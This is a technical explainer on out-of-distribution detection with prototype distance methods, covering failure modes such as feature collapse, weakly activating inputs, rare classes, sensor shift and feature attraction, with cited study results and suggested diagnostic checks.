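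A user with some relevant OOD examples can run the same comparison. The probe can be a linear classifier trained on stored activation vectors and tested on held-out ones, preferably from a different OOD dataset.

| Probe's AUROC | Distance detector's AUROC | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 50% | Near 50% | The layer carries little usable signal | Another layer or network |
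| High | Much lower | The distance gives too little weight to the useful directions | Another distance |
| Almost 100% | Below about 65% | A trained class may be among the "OOD" inputs | Checking the test data |

*MOOD* (2026) found the first pattern in networks that predict the properties of materials. Linear probes averaged an AUROC of 54.3%, and the best distance detector for each test averaged only 55.3%, so a better distance formula is unlikely to help much there.

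Using a larger model trained on more varied data can help because it learns more features. But even with the largest version of DINOv2, the oracle's error was more than 5% when the OOD images closely resembled ImageNet classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues found 655 ImageNet validation images that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. Of these, 358 show a close sibling of the labeled class, such as a different breed. Every combination of network and detector tested accepted at least 51% of the 655 images as ID.

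Another remedy is to train the classifier with an extra class for "anything else". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested this on a network with two known classes, keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network flagged bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. The remedy therefore works best when the designer can predict what kinds of unfamiliar input will appear.

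### Features compressed too far

Center loss is an extra training term that makes classes compact by penalising the distance between each input's features and the centre of its class. *Don't Collapse Your Features* reports that it makes out-of-distribution detection worse, even though compact classes ought to suit a prototype detector.

The researcher trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and combined features from an early block, which respond more to texture, with features from the last block. The detector scaled these features to unit length and computed the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. A small network then turned this distance, the highest cosine similarity to a class mean and the spread of the softmax probabilities into an OOD score. The researcher trained this network on CIFAR-10 validation images, 5,000 house-number images and 2,000 images of random noise. The OOD test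 sets were other house-number images, 50 CIFAR-100 classes unrelated to CIFAR-10, and more noise. The table gives AUROCs.

| Version | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With center loss | 91.63% | 89.55% | 99.80% | 93.66% |
| Without center loss | 93.72% | 90.79% | 100% | 94.83% |
| With center loss, last block only | 89.88% | 89.67% | 98.57% | 92.70% |
| With center loss, scorer trained without house numbers | 92.22% | 89.14% | 99.97% | 93.77% |

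Removing center loss raised the average by 1.17 points, but the two averages being compared each come from a single training run. The researcher repeated only the version with center loss, and its average ranged from 92.09% to 94.48% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points. If the other version varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so chance could easily explain the gain. Chance could also easily explain the one-point benefit of adding the early block.

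The study also states that detection of house numbers got worse when the scorer was trained without them, but its results show a slight improvement, from 91.63% to 92.22%. The results also don't show how well distance works on its own, because the final score comes from a trained component that has seen house numbers. Even when the test uses different house-number images, that component can still recognize the dataset, which is the problem that *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* describes.

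Other studies found that compact classes help. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared the layers of a VGG17 network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with more neural collapse were better at OOD detection (correlation 0.77) and worse as a basis for learning new classes (correlation −0.60). This supports prototypes only indirectly, because the study measured detection with the energy score rather than prototype distance, and the layers differ in more than compactness.

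Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested distance directly. Their training method, CIDER, pulls features towards their class prototype and also pushes the prototypes $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_C$ apart. The second part minimises

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\log\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\neq i} e^{\mu_i^\top\mu_j/\tau},$$

where the prototypes have length 1 and $\tau$ is a constant. The sum is large when two prototypes point in similar directions. The idea is that an unfamiliar animal such as a fox tends to land between cats and dogs, so widening that gap makes it easier to detect. On CIFAR-100, CIDER had an average FPR95 of 46.9%, compared with 60.2% for k-NN on a network trained with an earlier method. It did not help everywhere. On photographs of places, its AUROC was 73.4%, four points lower than the earlier method's.

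Compactness alone therefore probably doesn't make detection worse. The more serious risk is that training removes the directions in which OOD inputs would differ from ID inputs. In the toy network with a cat unit, a dog unit and a third unit that affects neither class, an unfamiliar object produced (8, 1, 9). If training shrinks the third unit's response to everything, the same object might produce (8, 1, 0.1), which is almost identical to a typical cat's activations. Mahalanobis distance can still reveal the difference if ID inputs vary even less in that direction, but a constant added to the covariance matrix for stability limits how much it can magnify such a small deviation.

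Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, argue that this happens when all the training images share one setting, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. Features that identify the setting don't help to separate the classes, so training tends to suppress them, and a picture from a completely different setting may then look ordinary. They measure the compression with the effective rank of the features,

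$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i \log \hat\lambda_i\Big),$$

where $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the total variance in principal direction $i$. If four directions each hold a quarter of the variance, the effective rank is 4. In six of their eight datasets, it was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes, which they consider severe compression. For photographs of rocks, whose classes are much more varied, it was about 62 times the number of classes.

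A user can compute the effective rank from ID features alone. A value close to the number of classes is a warning that the detector may fail, especially if less than about a tenth of the variance lies within classes. It isn't proof, because even in the severely compressed networks, OOD inputs usually had more activity outside the main directions than ID inputs did.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose training the classifier to reproduce part of DINOv2's features as well, after removing the directions that separate the classes. On a ResNet-50, this lowered the average FPR95 on images from other settings by 11.6 points for Mahalanobis distance and 12.9 for k-NN. It requires retraining, so it can't help if the network has to stay as it is. DINOv2's features alone are a poor substitute, because they gave an FPR95 of 1.1% on images from other settings but 81.2% on new classes from the same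 setting.

### Inputs that barely activate the network

When activations can't be negative, as with spike counts and ReLU units, unusually weak activity can't increase the L1 distance from a prototype as much as unusually strong activity can. An input that activates no units is at a distance equal to the sum of the prototype's entries. Activity stronger than the prototype's can increase the distance without limit in a ReLU network. In a spiking network the distance is limited, but the limit is usually much higher than that sum because each unit can fire at every time step.

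Suppose a prototype's counts add up to 600. An input with the same pattern at a fraction $a$ of the strength is $600\,|1-a|$ away from the prototype. With a threshold of 450, the detector accepts this pattern at anything from 0.25 to 1.75 times its usual strength. With a threshold of 650, it also accepts an input whose counts are all zero.

Using medians can make this worse. A unit that fires for fewer than half of a cluster's inputs has a median of zero, so it adds nothing to the prototype's length but still adds to the distances of the in-distribution inputs that activate it. This raises the threshold without changing the distance to a silent input, which equals the prototype's length.

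This may have caused some of the spiking detector's misses, but that has not been tested. A test could compare the total spike counts of the missed images with those of ID images. If the totals are similar, something else caused the misses.

Before they have any OOD data, users can check whether the detector would accept an input that leaves every activation in the last hidden layer at zero. Such inputs always produce the same logits and hence the same predicted class. If the detector measures distance to the predicted class, it accepts them when that class's shortest prototype has a length no greater than the threshold. If it measures distance to the nearest class, it accepts them when any class has a prototype that short. Users can also feed in blank or very dim images to test the whole network, including its biases.

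One remedy is a second alarm for low total activity. To keep false alarms at about 5%, the designer could flag the least active 1% of calibration inputs and set the distance threshold to flag another 4%. *BootOOD* (2025) describes how neural collapse makes feature vectors similar in length across classes, so a single lower limit may be enough for a strongly collapsed network, but other networks probably need one per class. The limit will still flag some valid inputs, such as digits in thin, pale handwriting, and won't catch OOD inputs with normal total activity. Scaling the features to unit length removes the lopsidedness but also hides weak activity, and a vector of zeros can't be scaled to unit length.

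### Widely spread and rare classes

A class whose features vary a lot needs a high distance threshold to accept 95% of its own inputs, so it can also accept OOD inputs. This effect grows quickly with the number of directions in which the features vary. With ten directions, doubling the radius around a prototype multiplies the enclosed volume by 1,024.

To find such classes, the designer can run several OOD datasets through the detector and count the accepted inputs by predicted class. If one class receives far more than its share, the designer can give it several prototypes, each with a tighter threshold, or divide it into narrower classes and retrain. More prototypes won't help if the class is spread evenly over a large region. The designer then has to choose between more misses and more false alarms for that class.

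Rare classes have a different problem. Let $V$ be the average squared Euclidean distance of a class's vectors from their true mean. When the designer computes the prototype as the mean of $n$ of these vectors, the average squared distance to it is

$$V\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\ \text{for those } n \text{ vectors}, \qquad V\Big(1+\frac1n\Big)\ \text{for new ones.}$$

When a prototype is the average of five images, new images of the same class have an average squared distance from it 50% greater than those five do. With 500 images, the difference is 0.4%. The method therefore tends to raise too many false alarms for rare classes, particularly if the designer sets the threshold on the images used for the prototype.

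A simple way to check whether a class has enough images is to split them at random into two halves and compute a prototype from each. The average squared distance between the two prototypes is $4V/n$, where $n$ is the number of images and $V$ is the average squared distance from an image's activations to the true class mean. For 20 images, this is $0.2V$. If, over repeated splits, the two prototypes are almost as far apart as those of neighbouring classes, the class has too few images for a reliable prototype.

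Measuring each class's spread separately can worsen detection when data are scarce. Wang and Xiao scored ImageNet inputs by their similarity to five stored training vectors per class. The AUROC was 73.2% with a separate scale for each class and 87.1% with one shared scale, probably because so few images give a poor estimate of a class's spread. Replacing the five vectors with their average direction raised the AUROC to 90.2%, and averaging 12 vectors raised it to 91.2%.

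When a class has few examples, designers can borrow the covariance matrix and the threshold from larger classes, though this works poorly if the rare class has an unusual shape or spread. If a mistake would have serious consequences, it may be safer to send every input the network assigns to that class to a person until more examples are available.

### Known classes that look different

Changes in lighting, sensors or the population being photographed can move the features of a known class away from its prototypes, even when the classifier still labels the inputs correctly. Small shifts add up across many features. Suppose 512 independent features follow the detector's Gaussian model, and a new camera shifts each one by 0.3 standard deviations. The average squared Mahalanobis distance rises from 512 to 558, and the detector flags about 40% of in-distribution inputs instead of 5%.

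Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, using ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes in altered styles. For each class, they recorded which connections in the network carried unusually strong signals, then measured how much these patterns differed between classes. For the altered images, the differences were 66% smaller on a ResNet-50, 72% smaller on a vision transformer and 83% smaller on InceptionV3. They did not measure false alarms, and their comparisons based on activations alone gave inconsistent results. Their study suggests that changes of style disturb the structure that separates classes, but it does not show how far the inputs move from their prototypes.

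Two signs can help distinguish a changed sensor from a new kind of object, though neither is conclusive. A changed sensor usually raises the alarm rate for many predicted classes at once, often starting at a particular time or site, whereas a new kind of object is more likely to raise it for the few classes it resembles. A common change in the images is also the likely cause if the average difference between the flagged inputs' features and their prototypes points in much the same direction for every class.

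An acceptable overall false-alarm rate can hide a high rate in one group. If 90% of patients come from a hospital with a false-alarm rate of 4%, and the other 10% from one with a rate of 14%, the overall rate is 5%. Users should calculate the rate separately for each site, device and relevant population.

If the classifier still labels inputs from the new conditions correctly, the designer can add prototypes from those conditions and recalibrate, though the extra prototypes may also bring some OOD inputs within the threshold. If it often mislabels them, suppressing the alarms would hide a real problem, and the classifier needs more varied training data.

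Training on stand-in OOD images is a risky remedy because it can make the classifier less accurate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that this training helped a CIFAR-10 network detect most new classes but cut its accuracy by more than 10% on known classes with a changed appearance. The paper recommends deciding first whether the system should classify such images or flag them. For example, a food classifier should usually work in dim lighting, but a laboratory may want images from an unfamiliar microscope flagged even when the labels seem correct.

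### Pulling features towards prototypes

Some detectors move an input's features towards the known classes before scoring them, to try to bring ID inputs closer to their prototypes. This also brings OOD inputs closer. If the detector moves every vector the same fraction $a$ of the way to its nearest prototype, and that prototype remains the nearest, every distance to the nearest prototype is multiplied by $1-a$, so the order of the inputs and the AUROC don't change.

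The identity from Wang and Xiao implies that the movement improves AUROC only if it corrects the order of more ID–OOD pairs than it reverses. Suppose an ID input starts at a distance of 5 and an OOD input at 6, which is the right order. If the ID input moves 1 closer and the OOD input moves 3 closer, their distances become 4 and 3. Both inputs now look more typical, but the detector ranks them in the wrong order.

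Wang and Xiao also show which pairs matter when the movement is small. Let $m$ be the OOD input's score minus the ID input's score, $u$ the rate at which this margin changes as the movement begins, and $\eta$ the amount of movement. Under certain regularity conditions,

$$\frac{d\,\text{AUROC}}{d\eta}\bigg|_{\eta=0} = p_m(0)\;\mathbb{E}[u \mid m=0],$$

where $p_m(0)$ is the density of pairs with equal scores. Only pairs that are almost tied can change order after a tiny movement, so the average change over all pairs can point the wrong way.

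The experiments treat each class as a set of wells on a sphere. An input's features start at rest and roll towards the wells, and the detector keeps the best match to any class along the path. In the first version, all the candidate classes pull on the features at once. Even when the number of steps was chosen afterwards to give the best result, AUROC rose by only 0.1 to 0.8 points on the two CIFAR datasets and ImageNet-200. On the full ImageNet, it fell by 1.6 points for near OOD and 3.1 for far OOD.

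In the second version, only the best-matching class pulls. Wang and Xiao chose this version's settings on one part of the ImageNet validation data, tested them on another part, and applied them unchanged to the other datasets. The table compares AUROCs without movement and after five steps.

| Dataset | No movement | All candidate classes pull | Best match pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held-out part | 71.79% | 65.99% | 72.93% |
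| CIFAR-10 | 89.42% | 90.13% | 87.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.26% | 85.38% | 83.84% |
| ImageNet-200 | 88.09% | 86.73% | 87.53% |

The second version helped where they had tuned it and made detection worse in all nine runs on the other three datasets. None of the 20,205 paths they checked changed its best-matching class, so inputs drifting to the wrong class did not cause the losses. A gain on one dataset may therefore not carry over to another, even when inputs move only towards the class they already match best. Attraction can still help, since the first version improved both CIFAR results here.

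In a separate test with very small movements, the average change among the 5% of pairs closest to a tie correctly predicted whether AUROC would rise or fall in 14 of 15 runs. The average over all pairs was misleading on the three datasets to which the settings were transferred. These results support the theory only modestly, because the runs share validation images and most of the AUROC changes were less than a tenth of a point.

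A designer considering such a step can count the pairs it corrects and spoils on OOD data not used to tune it. With 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD inputs, there are a million pairs. If the step corrects 12,000 and spoils 15,000, AUROC falls by 0.3 points, and the designer should keep the original distances. If it corrects more than it spoils, that supports using the step only for similar OOD inputs, so it is worth repeating the count on several datasets.
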